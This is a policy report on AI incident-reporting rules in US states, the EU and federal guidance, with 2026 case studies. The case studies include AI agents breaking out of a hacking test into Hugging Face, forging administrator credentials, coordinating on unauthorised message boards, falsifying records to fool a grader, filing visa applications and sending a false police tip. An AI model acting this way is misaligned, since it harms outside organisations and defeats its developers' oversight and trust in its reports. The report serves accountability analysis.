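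A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest company that could receive one. A company deciding whether to hide an incident might reasonably fear the reaction of customers and investors more than the fine. Beyond incident reporting, the laws also penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework or making a materially misleading statement about it.

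Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions to detect violations. The group was campaigning for something stronger, but the text of the law supports its point. The paper also quotes Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

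### What developers may withhold

The redaction clauses are the closest these laws come to a priority rule. All three states let a developer remove material from its published framework and transparency reports if this is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The statutes provide no other grounds, whereas the list in Anthropic's voluntary policy is explicitly incomplete. A developer therefore can't remove material just because it is embarrassing, although it may be able to describe that material as a trade secret.

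The state AI laws let a developer remove a passage from a public document when that is necessary to protect a trade secret, even if the secret is minor and the passage would be very useful to people at risk. The laws do not require anyone to weigh the secret against the value of disclosing it, so in public documents a valid trade secret prevails over safety. The US workplace rule on chemicals requires a company to disclose a trade secret when a clinician needs it in an emergency, but the state AI laws have no equivalent exception.

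These clauses treat public safety as a reason to withhold information, but not as a reason to release it. That makes sense for a passage that would teach someone to make a weapon, but less sense for a statement that the developer's safeguards failed, which may alarm people without helping an attacker. The statutes use the term "public safety" for both situations, and the developer is the first to decide which one applies.

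A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years, which preserves evidence that an attorney general suing over a misleading document could presumably obtain through the courts. But nobody has to check the redactions routinely, and no clause in SB 53 entitles the Office of Emergency Services to see the full text.

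MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original RAISE Act would have let the state's attorney general read the unredacted safety protocol. The final version dropped that provision to match California, but it gave the new office power to make rules. The office may use that power to require developers to provide more information after an incident or to send it their frameworks. New York could therefore fix some of the weaknesses without new legislation.

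From January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, but the developer can insist that the auditor work on its premises, take no copies and limit note-taking. The developer may not make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules let someone outside the company compare the public version with the original while very few people see the redacted material.

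The auditor, whom the developer pays, can see unredacted information and then writes a report. Under the engrossed bill, the emergency agency and the attorney general, who enforce the law, receive the report only in redacted form. If they ask for access, they get a version with the same kinds of redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy in the officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters seem to have thought officials might obtain one, but the bill gives them no right to it.

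The redaction grounds apply to published documents, not to incident reports sent to the state, which the laws protect instead by exempting them from public-records requests. A developer therefore has little justification for hiding details from the agency. But the agency is entitled to only a short statement, so the developer can leave details out without justifying the omission. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published on 10 November 2026, concludes that California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the system well but are not all disinterested.

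Officials may also struggle to pass a warning on. California lets its attorney general and emergency office send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, but tells them to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security first. New York makes that consideration optional. New York's office may also forward summaries of internal risk assessments, which the corresponding California and Illinois provisions do not mention. Arnold and Llerena argue that such summaries may be the most likely source of information about threats to national security, and are far less useful if only one state has them.

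None of the three laws requires a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its AI system, and none expressly provides for the state to forward the report to a private victim. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies and the public. Until governments have that power, a company whose systems an AI agent has entered may not be told about a report that concerns it.

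SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A defence contract that prohibited a company from disclosing an incident could therefore override California's duty to report it. Partner agreements create a similar gap in the federal process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires developers of these models to track and document serious incidents and to report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

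The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, as the American laws mostly do, but its threshold is lower, with no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The definition covers a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

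The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods. They run from the time the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying its own weights out;
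- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Developers have twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, presumably because a breach can still spread, while it may take time to establish that a model contributed to a death. In either case, a reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause is enough to require a report.

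The first report can also be incomplete. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. This is much better than requiring a single short statement with optional amendments, because officials learn about the incident early and the company can't wait until its investigation is finished to report it, or stop reporting after the first notice.

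The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A developer that does not follow an approved code must show the Commission that it complies with Article 55 in another adequate way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that is a far more serious threat than California's $1 million penalty.

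The EU handles the conflict with secrecy by letting the authority see the information and restricting what it may do with it. Companies that follow the Code give the AI Office their Model Reports unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. The public may get only a summary, from which the developer can remove material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

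Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who receives information while applying the law to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must secure it properly and delete it when they no longer need it. Confidentiality does not prevent European authorities from exchanging information with one another or issuing warnings. As Arnold and Llerena note, Article 78(5) also allows them to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed suitable agreements. Under such an agreement, the US government could learn from European authorities about an incident at an American company.

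In the earlier model of disclosure, reporting to the AI Office is a confidential channel that should keep most of the public benefit. This depends on the Office having enough skilled staff to understand the reports and keeping its computers secure, since a collection of unredacted reports would be valuable to a spy. The Act also has gaps. Article 55 does not require developers to report near misses or notify victims. It is also less clear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only inside its American offices, because the Act applies mainly to models on the European market.

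### The federal position in the United States

CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, reported in September 2026 that no federal statute generally requires an AI developer to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. A company that discovers such behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public unless another law applies, such as one on data breaches or investor protection.

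All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that deceives people about the safety of its products. These laws protect customers and shareholders, so they may not cover an event that mainly endangers other people.

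The SEC rule nevertheless contains the best-designed exception discussed here. A company can temporarily delay its disclosure on grounds of national security or public safety, but only if the US attorney general, rather than the company, determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk and tells the SEC so in writing. The company may also leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response, but it must still disclose the incident itself. Legislators writing AI laws could copy nearly all of this.

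Congress has considered bills that would create a duty specific to AI, including the AI Incident Reporting Act. CNA describes a bill that would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Another proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking reasonable precautions, and one from November 2026 would offer relief from liability. None of these proposals creates a duty unless Congress passes it.

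The government has relied on voluntary cooperation to test models' capabilities. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified benchmark and for developers to give the government access to models before release if they choose. Classifying such tests makes sense because the questions could guide an attacker, and a developer that knew them could train its model to give reassuring answers. But critics have reasonably objected to the secrecy. Outsiders cannot judge whether a classified test is any good, and people at risk may never learn that a model has done alarmingly well on it. A developer can also decline to take part if it would rather not know the result or let officials know it.

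President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that the group will review how companies report breaches and other incidents, and recommend improvements under existing legal authorities. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by the start of February 2027.

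Later in October, after Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents involving its Claude models, the Force issued a statement calling it a critical national security duty to notify people and repair harm, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24 in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. It said that companies must report incidents immediately and cooperate with those affected, and that the government would not tolerate delay. The statement specified no penalties.

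The statement's legal force is doubtful. A task force cannot create a general duty to report by announcing one, and the statement as reported cites no penalty that a court could enforce. Jay Clayton, who leads the Force and is also director of national intelligence, called incident reporting a central priority in an interview on 17 October. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force was still considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that no duty yet existed. The statement may still change developers' behaviour, because they want government contracts and fear harsher regulation. It also goes further than the state laws by calling on companies to deal directly with the victims.

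### Control incidents and near misses

The most useful federal definitions come from non-binding guidance. On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), working with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten practices for companies that train and test highly capable AI agents. The practices address what the agencies call an "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures meant to limit the task or ensure human oversight.

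A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that these definitions differ from the usual idea of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, because the AI system is the source of a control incident. The event need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders.

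If an agent left its test network and read a stranger's database, without hiding its actions or hurting anyone, that would be a control incident under the federal definition but probably not a critical safety incident under the state laws. The federal definition does not require death, deception or evidence of catastrophic risk. A developer could usually apply that definition within hours, but would still have to decide what counts as "significant".

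The word "uninstructed" also excludes some serious events, because an agent's action counts as instructed if either its operator or an adversary directed it. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys, the result is not a control incident. This distinction helps engineers separate an agent that departs from its task from one that an attacker has hijacked. It matters less to the owner of the damaged system, who needs a warning either way.

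The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes advice that companies should meet their legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. They should also give the public details, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". The agencies could learn a great deal from early reports of near misses before anyone is hurt. But the words "where appropriate" and "feasible" leave the developer to settle the conflict between disclosure and secrecy.

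An executive at the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices neglect the organisations whose systems the agents enter. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticism is fair because the document is mainly for companies that train or test agents, and the victims of an escaped agent often do neither.

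The guidance may become more important as the agencies develop it. NIST plans to revise its general handbook on responding to cybersecurity incidents, possibly with a separate part on AI misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It also intends to examine what evidence companies should share. All three states can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of their own reporting rules, but only if that standard is at least substantially equivalent. Voluntary practices with no binding deadline seem unlikely to qualify.

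| Law or guidance | Trigger | Deadline for first report | Recipient | What may be withheld | Does the authority see the full text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | In published documents: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, matters covered by other laws | No express right |
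| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Same | No express right, but the office can make further reporting rules |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Same | The auditor does from 2028; officials receive a redacted audit report |
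| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Two, five, ten or fifteen days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In public summaries: details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Yes for Model Reports under the Code, unless national security law prevents it |
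| SEC rule for public companies | Cybersecurity incident material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Investors and the public | Technical details that would hinder the response; the US attorney general can authorise a delay | No separate report |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October 2026 | Control incident or near miss | None binding | NIST and the NSA; the public where appropriate | Anything, because sharing is voluntary | No right to it |

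## What happened when incidents tested the rules in 2026?

In most of these incidents, the longest delay came before the developer knew anything had happened. Once developers knew, some told the people affected within a day and others took weeks. The law played only a small part. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and the European Commission received reports of several incidents but did not say exactly when.

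Each delay has up to three parts: the time from the event to its detection, from detection to notifying the affected party or an authority, and from that notification to public disclosure. The first depends mainly on monitoring, although a company also chooses how hard to look. The other two depend on when the company decides to tell others.

### The breach of Hugging Face

During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They entered its production systems on 11 July 2026, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in three days later.

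Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it had finished checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. In it, the company told users to replace their access tokens and said it had informed law enforcement. It didn't know whose model had carried out the attack. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or a freely available one without restrictions, and both guesses were wrong. The error did little harm, and users could protect their accounts without knowing who the attacker was.

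OpenAI did not know either. In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had used them. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

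Counting from 11 July, OpenAI took eight days to detect the agents' activity, one more to connect it to Hugging Face and inform the company, and another to tell the public, on 21 July. The last two steps were quick, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack, told the police and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long, so its speed is weak evidence of what it would do if nobody else knew.

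OpenAI had also been receiving warnings for longer than the eight days suggest. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff found agents using a message board during the same kind of hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They took it offline and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face.

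According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. This looks more like a failure to share information inside the company than a decision to hide it from outsiders. OpenAI has not explained why the May observation didn't reach the people who needed it. The cause could have been restricted access to information, overwork, or a failure to see that the observation mattered.

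OpenAI did promptly notify one outside company. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes the software running on the compromised server, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Software companies have an established custom of reporting such flaws to the maker, but they had none for reporting that an AI agent had exploited one without instruction. Nothing in OpenAI's chronology suggests that it told an outside authority about the agents' behaviour at that stage.

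### Was it a critical safety incident?

Of the three state laws on AI incidents, only California's was in force. The breach caused no death, injury or mass damage, so only the law's category on deceiving the developer could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's conditions in July, when little was known about how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provided much of the missing evidence on 26 August. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

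**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether this condition was met, because the public accounts did not say whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues later examined the agents' records and found that at least 20 per cent of those agents were clearly interested in falsifying them, and that about 7 per cent of the records contained falsified entries. The falsifications they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Where the agents gave a reason, it was always to fool the program they believed would score their work, never people. The scoring was OpenAI's, so there is a reasonable case that the agents were trying to deceive the developer.

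**To subvert its controls or monitoring.** A program that marks test answers may not count as a control or monitoring. OpenAI's version did not perform the check the agents were trying to defeat, though this may not matter, because the law refers to the purpose of the deception. A better argument for applying the category is that the agents forged administrator credentials to get into OpenAI's own systems. A forged credential is deceptive in the ordinary sense, and the systems it opened were certainly controlled. A company could reply that this is ordinary hacking, and that this reading would extend the category to a large share of cases where a model breaks into its developer's systems.

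The condition that the behaviour occur **outside an evaluation designed to elicit it** is probably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. OpenAI designed the test to draw out hacking skills against assigned targets, not deception or an attack on an uninvolved company.

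The condition **in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk** is the one Arnold and Llerena think hardest to meet, because the attack did so little damage. They add that autonomous hacking skills make a model's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Still, the company's alarm about its own model does not prove that mass casualties have become materially more likely.

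The evidence published in August strengthens the case on deception much more than the case on catastrophic risk. A cautious company could have filed a report, but a company that preferred silence could have made a respectable legal argument for not filing one.

California's officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. It is unclear from his remark which condition was missing, and he spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of falsified records. The office later said the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with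 SB 53".

California lost little information through the narrow reading this time, because OpenAI's public statement of 21 July contained more than the law's "short and plain statement" would have required. The reading would matter more if the victim had noticed nothing. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened his own investigation of the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.

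### What OpenAI told the European Union

The European Commission confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it of the Hugging Face breach, Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, praised the cooperation but would not describe what the company had said. Officials later told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before these became public, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For OpenAI this presumably means before its own announcement on 21 July, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Even a notice on 23 July would have met that deadline, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI learned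 that its models were involved.

Lawyers may still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the Act's duties apply once a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on this model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. If the unreleased model had acted alone, the case that OpenAI had to report would have been weaker.

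A second case raised doubts about timing. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a noticeboard. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Next Web reports that neither OpenAI nor the EU's AI Office had detected the activity. Reuters tied the activity to OpenAI in early September, almost four months after it began.

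The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but refused to say when. The public therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident promptly or only after the researchers found it. There may be good reasons to keep the contents of such a report confidential, but disclosing the date alone would not help an attacker.

It is also unclear when OpenAI learned about the wiki. Its August summary described rare cases in which agents had used outside systems to exchange messages during training, and gave a hypothetical example. OpenAI therefore knew about this kind of behaviour before the story broke, but it may not have known about this site. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI responded that the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour during training, evaluation or use, and that the company was working with dozens of regulators.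 OpenAI is right that companies have no common practice for informing the public. The excuse is weaker for reports to the Commission, which had published a template for serious incidents in November 2025.

In a third case, known as the "RubyGems" incident, OpenAI filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presents the missing report as a failure to follow the rules, but notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty to report applies.

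The Commission may now test these questions. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their breaches, including whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the breaches as failures to assess risk. Officially, the Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the answers.

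### The Australian Medicare statistics

An OpenAI model gained access to non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after learning of it and 84 days after it happened.

The first interval occurred because OpenAI failed to detect the access until it later searched old records. Such a search will naturally turn up some events long after they happened. The second occurred because OpenAI chose to finish investigating first, a decision for which it apologised publicly before it testified in Sydney.

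OpenAI had already shown in July that it could give partial notice. It informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and published its findings the next day, labelling them preliminary. The most obvious difference between the two cases is that Hugging Face and the public already knew of the July attack, while the Australian government knew nothing about the access to its statistics. This fits the earlier argument that a company is more likely to stay silent when disclosure would harm its own interests. But two cases can't establish that, and OpenAI may have acted differently because the July attack was far larger, or because in August it was working through a large backlog of possible incidents.

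The reason OpenAI gave for the delay was neither security nor commercial secrecy. A security argument would have been hard to make anyway, because a confidential warning to the Australian government would have been unlikely to help an attacker.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Days after OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April, so the earliest breach may have gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic then published within days, after informing the Commission. The testing firm Irregular also warned Anthropic in late July, so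 it is hard to know what the company would have found by itself.

Irregular had warned both companies in July, so Google took nearly two months to go public because it made a different decision about publication, not because of a difference in detection.

In October Anthropic disclosed several more incidents. In one, a model was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real form. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The public disclosure came at least four months after the first applications and at least one month after the last.

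The delays in the other case are easier to separate. In July a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the news was public by 9 October. The police complained that detecting and reporting the tip took roughly two months, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have informed the police a week or two sooner at most. They could still have spent weeks investigating the false tip before the 72 hours began.

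| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 8 days from the break-in, with warning signs from late May | 1 day | 1 day; the victim had gone public 5 days earlier |
| Medicare statistics (OpenAI) | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days | Public before the Sydney hearing |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Up to about 3 months | Commission told before publication, within days | Days |
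| False police tip (Anthropic) | About 2 to 3 months | Two weeks at most | Days |

### Reasons for waiting

The companies seldom gave security as a reason for delay. When journalists pressed OpenAI in late July for details of the Hugging Face attack, its president, Greg Brockman, said the company was still investigating. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that a spokesperson promised a technical report after the review but gave no date. The report appeared on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement.

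Security was also a good reason to withhold some of the technical detail. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it was still working with the software's maker to fix the flaw the agents had used. Publishing the method before the fix would have endangered other companies using the same software.

That reason does not explain why the July announcement left out the warning signs from May and June and the security incident of 5 July. OpenAI first described them publicly at the Black Hat conference on 5 August. Its investigators may not have connected these events by 21 July, although its staff had handled the 5 July incident. The omission also spared the company some embarrassing questions. The published record does not show which explanation is right.

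Legal caution is another possibility. OpenAI says it hired the security company CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way to keep the findings out of later lawsuits, but OpenAI has not said this was its purpose. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information also attract more scrutiny than those that say little. In July, KQED warned that other developers' silence did not mean they had had no similar incidents.

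### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI disclosed much more about the Hugging Face attack than California's law would have required even if it had applied. It published accounts of its own mistakes, with dates. On 28 July it announced that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the owners of affected services directly. It also let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt into its offices.

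The visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps in the data, so they had six. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' work, which OpenAI said were unredacted, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI did not pay the investigators for the assessment, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis, a contribution they valued at about $400,000. The investigators called the exercise an "excellent precedent".

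OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, including its period of 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the alert on 19 July. Under the agreed terms, the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise or how well the company had investigated and responded. They could not run the main model themselves, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report or see it before publication. The most important dates for judging OpenAI's disclosure therefore come from OpenAI itself. CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's side.

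OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One removal concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, and the reason given was intellectual property, so in this case the record does identify commercial secrecy as the motive. This information would help outsiders judge whether the model's training made the attack more likely, and a regulator could have received it in confidence.

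OpenAI has not explained why it kept its own response out of the inquiry. Six days may have been too short to cover it, and the company says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals. It also had an obvious interest in keeping outsiders away from what its staff knew in May and June. Bonta's investigation may examine this, since a state attorney general can choose which questions to ask without OpenAI's agreement.

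## Should developers commit to reporting dangerous capabilities before any harm?

Developers have good reason to commit to telling a government authority, in confidence, when a model shows a dangerous capability, even if the model has harmed nobody. The case for telling rivals or the public is weaker, because the news itself can help someone do harm. Whether to commit also depends heavily on what the authority may do with the report. In June 2026, the US government responded to warnings about an Anthropic model with an order that led the company to cut off every customer within hours.

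### Why a capability is harder to report than an incident

A capability found in testing has not harmed anyone yet, and there is often no specific day when it became dangerous. If a model gets slightly better at finding software flaws with each week of training, for example, a 72-hour reporting deadline would have no clear starting point. A company can start the deadline when the model reaches a set test score instead, but scores can overstate or understate what a model can do.

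Experts also disagree about what to measure. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, interviewed 66 of them for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). Many volunteered that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, and some pointed out that a test built for one company's model may not work on another's. Several also worried that if only a sudden jump triggers a report, a model could become dangerous through small improvements that nobody has to report.

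Testing can even be a crime. Someone who prompts a model into working out nuclear secrets may break US law by receiving them, and the only way to verify that a model can design a controlled substance may be to make the substance. Testers who risk prosecution have a reason not to look closely, or not to tell the government.

A capability report is also more sensitive than most news of an incident, because it can show criminals which model is worth stealing. The IAPS proposal explains that defenders gain time only if hostile people don't know about the capability, or know about it but can't get a model that has it. If the report leaks, only the second protection remains, so the damage depends heavily on how well the developer guards the model's weights. A leaked report could be disastrous if the weights are badly guarded, but the authority would then have even more reason to know about the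 capability, because it could press the developer to improve its security.

### Proposals for reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out who should receive each kind of information. Only governments would learn how a company builds and uses its models, including its current and planned training runs. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would all receive test results, descriptions of safeguards, reports of incidents and near misses, and evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as signs that a model gives more help with making a pathogen than existing tools do.

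Each recipient would then decide how to respond. A developer might change its safeguards or its emergency plans, and officials might ask for more tests or write new rules, with the independent experts advising both. A developer would receive other developers' reports only if it contributed its own, which would give each one a reason to join. Developers could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith.

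Kolt and colleagues leave open when a company should report, which could be a fixed number of days before release or whenever a model reaches a certain level of capability. A release date is easy to check, but it may come months after the company's staff start using the model. A capability threshold can trigger a report earlier, but people will argue about whether the model has crossed it. Their plan also spreads sensitive information, since every participating developer would hear that a rival's model had, for instance, become good at designing pathogens. They recognise this danger and suggest that companies could tell only some government bodies about the most sensitive capabilities.

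The IAPS proposal would limit reports to a smaller group. It draws on how security researchers report software flaws. Whoever discovers a dangerous capability, whether a developer, an outside tester or a government evaluator, reports it to a central government office called the coordinator. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to the agencies and companies that can act on it, while the public learns of it later, if at all.

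In the proposal's main worked example, a company tests a model partway through training and discovers that it can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The coordinator sends the company's report to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which repeats the test, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company strengthens the security around the model. Federal agencies and the company then work together to repair infrastructure flaws that the model helps them find. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

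This story is a best case, in which the company tests honestly, officials have the skill to repeat the test, and the repairs arrive before the attackers do. It shows how early notice could help, but not how often it would. Still, the plan is cheap, since IAPS estimated the office would need about $8 million a year and 15 staff to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. When IAPS published the proposal, an executive order from President Biden required some reports of this kind. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his June 2026 order lets companies decide whether to give the government access to a model before release.

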